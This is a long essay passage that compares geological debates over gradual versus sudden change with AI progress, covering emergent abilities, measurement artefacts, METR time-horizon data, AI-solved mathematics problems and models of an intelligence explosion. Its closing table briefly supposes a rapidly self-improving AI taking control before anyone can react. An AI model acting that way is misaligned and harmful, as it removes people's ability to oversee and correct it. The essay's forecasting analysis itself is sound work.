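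Sammy Martin's response to the published conversation came closest to a geological argument. It describes two imaginary physicists in 1870 discussing whether anyone will ever make an explosive far more powerful than dynamite. The gradualist expects small improvements, because many people are already working on explosives and there are many ways to make them a little better. The catastrophist points to the Sun, whose output suggests a source of energy unlike anything in use on Earth.

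The gradualist answers that the Sun may be an enormous ball of gas, heated as its own weight compresses it. That would be familiar physics on a huge scale, and nobody could copy it without building something the size of a star. But Kelvin had calculated that a Sun powered this way could not have shone for as long as the Earth seemed to have existed. The catastrophist concludes that the Sun must have some unknown source of energy, and argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if, when people learn to release it, the result were about as strong as the best chemical explosives. The gradualist accepts the logic but doubts Kelvin's calculation.

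Kelvin had used the argument in the opposite direction, to conclude that the Earth must be younger than geologists believed. Martin's catastrophist has to trust Kelvin about the Sun and the followers of Hutton and Lyell about the age of the Earth. In 1870 this position was reasonable but far from safe, because geologists had no reliable way to date rocks.

Even with both premises, the clue showed only that matter contains a great deal of energy, not that people could release it all at once. The Sun produces less heat per kilogram than a human body, and has lasted so long because it uses its fuel slowly. The physicists of 1870 could have inferred that their theories were missing something without being able to predict a bomb.

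Martin pointed out that the comparison fails for AI. The catastrophist of 1870 had a calculation that ruled out a scaled-up version of familiar physics, but nobody in 2021 had a similar proof that human intelligence could not be a scaled-up version of what neural networks were already doing. Yudkowsky thought that the networks of the time learned mostly shallow patterns and lacked something humans have, while Shah saw no sign of a difference in kind.

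## How measurement makes gradual change look sudden and sudden change look gradual

People who study AI takeoff sometimes disagree about which past advances, such as the transistor, were jumps, partly because the answer depends on how often someone looks and what they measure. Geologists have the same difficulty with rocks, and some of their ways of dealing with it also work for AI.

### Gaps in the record

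Later geologists have found that gaps of the kind Lyell described are very common. In rivers and shallow seas today, sediment builds up so quickly that similar ancient deposits could have formed in a fraction of the time their dates allow. According to *The emptiness of the stratigraphic record*, the gaps may represent more time than the surviving rock does.

Published AI models are also scattered samples of a process that continues between them. METR, an organization that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The research group Epoch AI found that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. Both increases fit the longer trend, and OpenAI released several other models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but someone who had seen only these three models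 would think that AI had taken two enormous leaps.

A company can also create a gap by holding models back. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, imagines that every other laboratory has given up and Anthropic has an unreleased model far better than anything on sale. Anthropic could release it all at once or sell a hundred small upgrades first, ending with the same model either way. On a chart of scores, the single release would look like a jump and the upgrades like a slope. On a chart of how often a new model took first place, the upgrades would look like an unprecedented burst of progress.

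Researchers inside a laboratory have a smaller version of this problem, because they save copies of a model, called checkpoints, only at intervals during training. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a language model that seemed to make several breakthroughs at once in predicting words from contexts of different lengths. The breakthroughs came late in training, when the checkpoints were further apart, which may be why they looked simultaneous.

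A gap in the record is consistent with either gradual or sudden change. Outsiders who see only the released models could therefore wrongly assume a jump, or wrongly assume there were intermediate steps they hadn't seen, as Lyell did for the end of the Cretaceous.

### The Signor–Lipps effect

In 1982 the paleontologists Philip Signor and Jere Lipps described how an incomplete fossil record can make a sudden extinction look gradual. The last known fossil of a species almost never comes from its last surviving member (Wikipedia, *Signor–Lipps effect*).

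Suppose many species die out at the same moment. A geologist finds a common species once in every 10 centimeters of rock, on average, and a rare one once in every 5 meters. The last fossil of the common species will lie about 10 centimeters below the level of the extinction, and the last fossil of the rare species about 5 meters below it. If the rock built up at a centimeter every thousand years, the rare species will seem to have disappeared half a million years before it did. With many species of varying rarity, the sudden extinction will look like a long decline. Large dinosaurs left few skeletons, so they could easily seem to have declined gradually before the asteroid impact.

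One of the two authors later wrote, in a mailing-list message headed *All kinds of odd extinct observat*, that fossils by themselves cannot distinguish sudden extinctions from gradual ones. This is a little too pessimistic, because statisticians can work out how far below the boundary the last fossils should lie if all the species died together, and compare this with what geologists find. But a record that fits a sudden extinction may also fit a gradual one. In *Sudden, Gradual, or Stepwise?*, Wang (2002) proposed extending the tests to other patterns, such as extinction in several steps.

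The same reasoning applies to first appearances, since the oldest known fossil of a species is younger than the species itself. Paleontologists call this the Jaanusson effect, or sometimes the Sppil–Rongis effect, which is Signor–Lipps spelled backward. It is the closer match for AI, because people can only record an ability after they think to test for it. If a new model gained twenty abilities at once, users might find the obvious ones in days and the obscure ones over several years, so the record would show steady progress.

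Something like this probably happened with chain-of-thought prompting, where the user has a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that the technique helped Google's LaMDA models only when training had used about 10²³ calculations. GPT-3, from 2020, had used about three times as many, but researchers did not publish the technique until 2022. If GPT-3 resembled LaMDA in this respect, part of its ability went unnoticed for about two years. Unlike paleontologists, AI researchers can retest an old model if its maker has kept it available.

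### Emergent abilities and the choice of scale

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), then improved sharply. In the Word in Context test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected its basic design was at fault. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance. Nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

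In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring had produced most of these jumps. Suppose a task takes L steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a mistake in one step does not affect the others. If the task earns no credit unless every step is right, the chance of success is

P(task) = p^L

| Success per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
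|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | almost 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Success per step rises by 10 points from the first row to the second, and by 9 from the second to the third. Success on the ten-step task rises by 24 points and then by 55. Success on the hundred-step task barely seems to change until the third row.

Strict scoring also requires a large test. A model that gets half its steps right will complete only about one ten-step task in a thousand, so it will usually score zero on a test of a hundred such tasks. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 family more arithmetic problems, every model did better than chance. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sharp rise became smooth.

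"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only for ranking the right choice first. The paper also showed that a strict enough rule can make image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly.

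Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, and they found that small models were already improving on loss, a finer measure of how badly a model predicts text. But they pointed out that loss did not explain why the other scores rose sharply or let anyone predict when they would.

Later research has supported parts of both positions. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examined tasks on which performance seemed to jump between finished models of different sizes, and found that scores rose smoothly over the course of training. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think Schaeffer's work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that some abilities appear only when a model's loss falls below a threshold,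 and that the threshold remains under finer scoring. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness as contested.

The most helpful reply is *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025). Most earlier studies had trained one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting conditions. Near the critical size, some models had learned a method that worked on the longer numbers, others failed almost completely, and few fell in between. As size increased, the share of successes rose gradually, so the average score rose fairly smoothly while the most common score jumped.

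The two groups remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, so strict scoring had not created them. They found a similar split among 80 partly retrained copies of a real language model with half a billion parameters. All the copies of a model three times as large did about as well as chance or better. This evidence suggests that a single model can make a real jump even though the probability of the jump changes gradually with size. Testing whether the same is true of the largest models would require training hundreds of them, which would cost far too much.

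The right scale depends on what someone wants to know. Success per step is easier to forecast, but someone who needs a ten-step job done cares about whether the whole task succeeds. For that person, the rise from 0.11 to 0.90 is real, even if success per step improved smoothly.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent and permanent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence is not strictly true. Suppose a model that gets 80 percent of its steps right learns to notice every error and retry the step once. Its success rate per step rises to 96 percent, and its success rate on the ten-step task rises from 11 to 66 percent. A test of first attempts at single steps would not show this improvement.

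### What averages hide and create

Averages can hide jumps that are visible in a single example. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a small language model. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated string of numbers. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, at a different time in each run. Larger models usually jumped earlier.

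The jump came when the model's attention patterns changed. These patterns determine which earlier words the model uses to make a prediction. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new patterns into the checkpoint from before the jump, that checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance. For most of training the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so "abrupt" here means within less than 1 percent of the run. The smooth rises in *Training Trajectories* were in averages over many questions, whereas Baherwani and colleagues followed one question at a time. This probably explains some of the difference between the results.

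Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that such jumps happen throughout training and that researchers miss them by averaging all the losses into one curve. They trained a small model to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples whose losses fell at the same time, they could see the model learning to handle separate digit positions. To see it learn to carry a digit, they had to break the losses down further, by the direction the model's parameters were moving in.

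A smooth trend can even consist entirely of jumps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a model learns separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most useful ones first. If the nth skill matters in a share of the text proportional to 1/n^(1+α), the error that remains after n skills is roughly proportional to

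1/n^α

Researchers find the same kind of smooth curve in scaling laws. When α is 1, a model that learns ten times as many skills has about a tenth of the remaining error. Michaud and colleagues found tentative evidence that skills in real language models follow such a pattern.

An average over many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, can also hide a sudden change. In a simple average of 50 benchmarks, a leap from 0 to 100 percent on one of them raises the average by only 2 points, while a leap of 30 points on all 50 raises it by 30. A smooth average is therefore good evidence that AI did not suddenly improve at everything, but poor evidence about any one ability, including a dangerous one.

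Combining benchmarks can also create a change of pace. Epoch AI puts scores from many benchmarks onto a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that it can compare models that never took the same tests. It assumes that

score = σ(a(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and a is how sharply the benchmark separates models. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. As Lewis points out, the choice of curve determines how far apart two models are. On the usual curve, scores of 27 and 88 percent are three units apart, and another curve might fit the data just as well and give a different distance. He accepts that this would hardly affect the broad trend.

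Lewis is more concerned about an apparent acceleration in 2024. Benchmarks published from that year onward separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones, and many test the step-by-step reasoning that new models were good at. METR's time horizon also seemed to accelerate in 2024, but this may not be independent confirmation, because METR's test joins a set of very short software tasks to a set of longer ones. Success on the longer tasks should rise more steeply, for the same reason as in the table above, so the join could produce a bend even if progress were steady. Lewis calls the evidence for his explanation of the index far from conclusive. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a method for finding accelerations that assumes progress changes speed at a single date, though real accelerations may be more gradual.

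### The Sadler effect

In 1981 the geologist Peter Sadler compared published rates of sedimentation and found that they fell as the period of measurement got longer. His data covered periods from minutes to 100 million years. Measurement errors and the squashing of old sediment contributed to the pattern, but the main cause was that sediment builds up in bursts, with pauses and erosion in between.

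*Self-affine time series* gives an example in which 4 kilometers of sediment build up in 3 million years, or 1.33 millimeters a year. Suppose that nothing accumulates for the next 3 million years, and another 4 kilometers do in the 3 million after that. The average over the whole 9 million years is only 0.89 millimeters a year, although the bursts were equally fast. If each burst also contains pauses, still shorter measurements will give still higher rates. When deposition and erosion alternate at random, the net thickness grows with the square root of time, so the rate R over a period T follows

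R ∝ T^(−1/2)

and a period a hundred times as long gives a tenth of the rate.

The bias arises because geologists can measure a rate only where sediment exists. Over short periods they measure bursts of deposition and leave out the pauses between them. Someone who compared a modern riverbed with ancient rock could easily conclude that deposition had sped up.

Sadler also used the effect to estimate how much of the record is missing. If sediment builds up at an average of 1 millimeter a year over periods of a thousand years but 0.1 millimeters a year over millions of years, only about a tenth of the thousand-year periods have left any rock. McShea and Raup (1986) objected that published rates were too biased for such estimates, and that the thickest known deposits might be nearly complete. Geologists can now date individual rock sequences much more closely. Hagen (2024), in *Sediment Accumulation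 Rates and High-Resolution Age-Depth Models*, explains that they can therefore get enough measurements from one place to avoid relying on large compilations. The effect also matters less where there is little erosion (*Pacing Early Mars fluvial activity at Aeolis Dorsa*, 2012).

AI progress looks faster over short periods if people measure it when a new model comes out. Suppose the best model's ability doubles once a year, on a single day. Measured over the month that includes that day, the rate is twelve doublings a year. Measured over ten years, it is one, and measured between releases, it is zero. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*, GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, and the top score did not change in that time. Since then the lead has changed 17 times, and the typical leader has lasted about seven weeks, so measuring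 progress over six months is now much less misleading than it was in 2023.

The usual precaution is to compare periods of equal length, such as the last two years with the two before. But if AI progress is accelerating, the average over a very long period, such as ten years, will be lower than the current rate.

### Which events do most of the work

Wolman and Miller compared river floods of different sizes by multiplying the sediment each size moves by how often it happens. If larger floods each move four times as much sediment as smaller ones but happen a tenth as often, they move only 40 percent as much in total. In their data, very large floods became rare faster than the sediment they moved increased, so moderate flows that come once or twice a year moved the most in total.

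They also found exceptions. In smaller river basins the flow varies more, and rare floods carry a larger share. Where ordinary flows are too weak to move the material, as with the basalt of the scablands, only rare floods can move it.

Earthquakes follow the opposite pattern. With each step up in magnitude, they become about ten times rarer but release about 32 times as much energy. The total energy from earthquakes of magnitude M is therefore proportional to

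10^(−M) × 10^(1.5M) = 10^(0.5M)

and each magnitude contributes about three times as much as the one below. For every earthquake of magnitude 8 there are about ten of magnitude 7, but those ten together release only about a third as much energy. The pattern has to stop at some maximum size, since no fault is endless, but up to that point the few largest earthquakes dominate the total.

A few decades of records can therefore give a good estimate of the sediment in many rivers, but not of the energy from earthquakes. An event with a return period of 1,000 years has about an 82 percent chance of being absent from a 200-year record, by the formula that quantified Whewell's argument. The rate estimated from that record would be zero if the event is absent, and five times the true rate if it occurs once.

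It is not clear whether AI progress is more like the rivers or the earthquakes. The lead in AI has changed often since early 2024, which might suggest many moderate steps. But even if one change of leader in twenty brought an enormous jump, there would be about a 42 percent chance of seeing no such jump in 17 changes.

All these calculations assume that the process stays the same. Glacial Lake Missoula released a flood roughly once a century. Someone who had calculated that rate at the end of the ice age would have expected another flood within a few generations, but the lake's ice dam melted and the floods stopped.

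Rates can also rise. If an event has a return period of 1,000 years, the chance of at least one in the next 50 years is about 5 percent. If a change in conditions cuts the return period to 50 years, the chance rises to 63 percent, and a record from before the change will not show this. This is a particular problem for AI, which can change how it is developed.

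## What AI progress has looked like from 2022 to December 2026

On a chart where every doubling of AI ability has the same height, steady growth of the kind Lyell expected would appear as a straight line, and jumps like Cuvier's revolutions would appear as steps. Growth that follows a constant law but keeps speeding up would appear as a smooth upward curve. The record since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 looks mostly like a straight line that has recently begun to bend upward, although results in mathematics changed abruptly.

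### The length of task that AI can complete

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, gives one of the longest continuous records of AI ability. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains the method. People with suitable expertise work through software and reasoning tasks while METR records how long they take. AI models then try the same tasks, and do worse as the tasks get longer. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* notes that any task can be placed on this scale, however different it is from the others. A task's length is the time it takes a person, and a model may need far less.

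The newsletter Understanding AI gives the horizons of five well-known models. The last column below is worked out from their release dates.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Average doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | about 1 month |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | about 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | about 4 months |
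| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

The first doubling time is misleading because the release dates make ChatGPT and GPT-4 look closer together than they were. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT. The later figures suggest progress sped up, but they depend on which models are in the table.

METR's own estimates use many more models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days from 2023 onward. At the first rate, the horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year, and at the second, almost sevenfold. Since the longer period includes most of the shorter one, growth before 2023 must have been slower than the 196-day average.

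Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. At the recent pace, the horizon doubles in a little over four months, so Opus 4.6 was about two months ahead of the trend, far too little to count as a discontinuity.

Success half the time is a low standard for most work. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple way to convert it into other standards, by assuming that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. In that case

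P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the time horizon. A model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of a little under 4 hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 10 minutes. The choice of standard hardly affects the trend, because METR found that the 80 percent horizon doubled as quickly as the 50 percent one.

In March 2025, METR pointed out that despite rapid gains on its test tasks, AI still could not reliably do fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's job.

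### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The time horizon measures finished models, but METR also examined how one company was making them. Its staff worked at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

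METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a true multiple near 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. Other analyses of the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

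When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the released models alone fit a single step up at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Including the unreleased models fills the gap in the record, as the coal beds of northern England did for geologists, and makes it look as if the rate of progress increased.

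*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the faster pace. If the change had come from Anthropic giving its recent models much more computing power, the pace could soon fall back. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2.

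People still run the research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. A doubled pace is the best available estimate, but the published data alone would also fit a much smaller change.

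Studying one company does avoid a problem with industry-wide figures, which can show growth speeding up even when each company grows at a steady rate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Throughout, OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose.

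Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although each company's growth rate stays constant. An index that tracks the best model from any company can steepen for the same reason, when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so a change in which company leads cannot explain its result.

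If METR is right, the rate of AI progress has changed within only two or three years, so Lyell's uniformity of rate does not hold for AI. Uniformity of process fits better, since companies still improve models through training runs and research, but AI now does part of that research.

### Famous problems in mathematics

The abrupt change came in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the researcher Damon Binder (writing as djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for one year was four. The new pace was equivalent to 64 a year, up from an average of less than one.

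AI was responsible for most of the change. Binder also looked at the top 300 problems, 95 of which were resolved in 2026. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) reports that AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 88 of those, and people working alone resolved the other seven. Binder estimated that six months had produced about 25 years' worth of progress.

The rate of solving famous problems thus rose about seventyfold while, on METR's estimate, Anthropic's models were improving only twice as fast as before. Part of the explanation is that mathematicians have already tried and failed to solve open problems, so an AI system can improve for years without solving one. Models went from failing at multiplication to winning gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, and none of this progress showed up in the count of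 famous open problems solved. Then, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models.

AI can also try thousands of problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a set of results that OpenAI released in October. The company had given its model about 4,000 open problems, and the model made progress on 372 of them, or 9 percent. It fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 percent. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly 100 to 1,000 dollars. With a 9 percent success rate on hard problems, a mathematician might publish a few such results in a career, but a model can produce hundreds in a week.

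Ord's formula shows how sharp the change can be in a hypothetical case of 4,000 problems that would each take a mathematician 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

| Time horizon | Chance of solving each problem | Expected number solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | about 1 in a million | 0.004 |
| 200 hours | 0.1 percent | 4 |
| 400 hours | 3 percent | 125 |
| 800 hours | 18 percent | 707 |

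Each row is one doubling, and at the recent pace the last two together would take under nine months. Ability grows the same way from row to row, just as water in Glacial Lake Missoula could rise steadily for decades before the ice dam floated.

Real problems vary in difficulty, which would spread the rise over a longer time. AI companies also deliberately set out to solve famous problems in 2026, so some of the suddenness came from when they chose to try. Counterexamples, which refute a conjecture with a single case, made up only 21 percent of OpenAI's results, so the suddenness did not come from solving one easy kind of problem. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of those by people over the past decade.

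### How AI research could speed itself up

Mathematics shows a threshold in the effects of AI. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI would change the growth of ability itself.

Suppose the first doubling of AI ability takes 12 months and every later one takes r times as long as the one before it. If r is below 1, the total time for all the doublings is

12 + 12r + 12r² + … = 12 / (1 − r) months

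When r is 0.8, the doublings take 12 months, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 and so on, and they all fit within 60 months. The first ten take about 54 months and multiply the AI's ability by roughly a thousand. The next ten multiply it by another thousand in less than six months. When r is 1, every doubling takes a year and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and growth slows, though ability still increases.

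| Length of each doubling compared with the last | First 3 doublings | First 10 doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 29 months | 54 months | 60 months |
| 0.95 | 34 months | 96 months | 240 months |
| 1 | 36 months | 120 months | no limit |
| 1.05 | 38 months | 151 months | no limit |

This is the growth model from the DeepMind safety plan in another form, with r equal to 2^(1−γ). In the last three rows, a process that will run away and one that will gradually slow down are less than four months apart after three doublings. Errors in measuring AI ability could easily hide a difference of that size, so a few years of smooth progress cannot show which kind of process produced the data.

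METR's finding does not settle the question either. METR modeled whether AI can keep accelerating its own progress if computers and staff stay fixed. Anthropic was adding both, which accounted for some of its speed.

No real quantity can double infinitely often in five years, so the ideal case must stop holding at some point. One limit is work that AI cannot yet do. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and the rest of the work takes as long as before, even instant coding can only double the researcher's output.

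Experiments are another limit, because researchers need to train models to find out whether an idea works, and training takes time and computers. Suppose that, in the case where r is 0.8, the experiments needed for each doubling take at least two months. Progress then accelerates for a little over four years before becoming ordinary exponential growth, with ability doubling every two months, or increasing 64-fold a year.

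That limit might not stay fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. Training the same model then takes less time, and the next round of experiments can go faster. Whether this happens quickly enough is an empirical question and one of the main points on which forecasters disagree.

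### Tadepalli's two conditions

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, tried to estimate from recent data whether the loop could sustain itself. In October 2026 he published a model that separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

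An intelligence explosion requires fast enough progress in both the range of tasks AI can do and how efficiently it does them. If AI becomes extremely efficient at nine tenths of the work but cannot do the rest, progress is limited by the people who do the last tenth. If AI can do every task but does not become more efficient, a fixed stock of computers can run only a fixed amount of AI labor, which has to cover more tasks. Meanwhile, new ideas get harder to find, so progress slows.

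Tadepalli turns each condition into a ratio that has to exceed 1. For efficiency, the ratio is

efficiency growth / growth in research effort = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Both are continuous yearly rates, equivalent to about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold growth a year. Each doubling of total research effort has therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely enough to produce the next doubling.

Capability is harder to observe, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and he estimates how much research work consists of long tasks from the human times in METR's test. His ratio is

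k · s · g / ((1 − σ) · 0.86) = 3.45

Here g is the growth rate of the time horizon (1.93 a year), and s is the share of that growth from better software (46 percent). The number k (1.31) measures how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, and σ (0.61) measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another.

These numbers are all uncertain, so Tadepalli drew them at random 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published estimates. The efficiency ratio exceeded 1 in 56 percent of the draws and the capability ratio in 85 percent. Both exceeded 1 in 49 percent, and in those draws the model produces an intelligence explosion. In another 37 percent, only a lack of efficiency prevented one.

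Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure depends on the ranges he chose, and the data are too poor to support an exact estimate. His firmer conclusion is that efficiency is more likely than capability to hold AI back, since it had the lower ratio in 80 percent of the draws. The result also depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 percent of the fastest fifth did.

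Published estimates of that growth differ by more than a factor of ten. One study measured how much less computing power AI needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, and estimated a rate of 1.17 a year. Another counted only training improvements that work equally well at any scale, and estimated 0.09 a year. Tadepalli's central figure is a weighted combination of these two estimates and two others.

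The capability ratio may be less reliable than it looks, because it assumes that a model can do a task once it succeeds half the time. On that assumption, with k at 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over 60 percent of the research work that people still have to do, which at the recent pace comes to more than 90 percent in a year. METR did not see a change that large at Anthropic, where AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important work on its own. The ratio does not depend much on the recent speedup, since the slower 196-day doubling time would still give about 2.3.

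The model also omits factors that could slow or speed up progress. It does not include the computing power that experiments need, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion. It also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes far better than people at choosing which experiments to run. That would let researchers learn more from the same computers, and it is central to some of the faster forecasts. Finally, AI never takes over research completely in the model, so the model cannot describe what would happen after that.

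### What forecasters expected in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is among those who expect very fast progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. Before that, the author with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. In the update, they also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the forecast has the same weaknesses as such estimates.

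Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation from METR's result puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who has written widely on the economics of AI, has long expected slower progress. In a discussion published in November 2023, he and Kokotajlo estimated how long it would take for AI to be able to do 99 percent of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median estimate was four years and Erdil's was forty. Progress since then has fit Kokotajlo's estimate better, but his four years are not yet up, and AI's strong results on software tasks don't show that it can do nearly every remote job.

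Their disagreement is partly about the feedback loop. Tadepalli collects estimates of the returns to software research, including 0.83 for computer chess, by Erdil and two colleagues, and 1.89 for language models, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. If AI did all the research and parallel projects never duplicated one another, each doubling of efficiency would take about 15 percent longer than the last under the chess estimate, and about 28 percent less time under the language-model estimate. The chess data are better, but language models are much closer to the systems in question.

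Some recent forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. But the low end of METR's range is 1.3, so the error may be smaller than it appears.

Kokotajlo and Erdil could be describing the same smooth equation with different numbers in it. Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency, 1.07, means that each doubling takes about 96 percent as long as the last. If the estimate were about 6 percent lower, growth would no longer accelerate, and the data are not precise enough to detect so small a difference. A smooth law of AI progress can still have an abrupt outcome, just as the steady mechanism of Huxley's clock makes its hammer strike suddenly. The steady doublings before 2026 are therefore weak evidence that progress afterwards will be gradual.

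## Whether harm from AI would build up slowly or strike at once

Forecasting how fast AI will improve is not enough to forecast how fast it will do harm, because capability and harm can each develop gradually or suddenly, which gives four combinations. An ability can grow for years before anyone uses it to do serious damage, and a new one can appear almost overnight but take decades to change ordinary life.

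| | Harm builds up gradually | Harm strikes suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability grows gradually** | Employers and governments replace people with slightly better AI each year, until people have little influence left. | AI gets steadily better at biology, and one day somebody uses it to make a deadly virus. |
| **Capability jumps** | A laboratory makes a breakthrough, businesses take decades to adopt it, and inequality widens as they do. | An AI that has rapidly improved itself takes control before anyone can react. |

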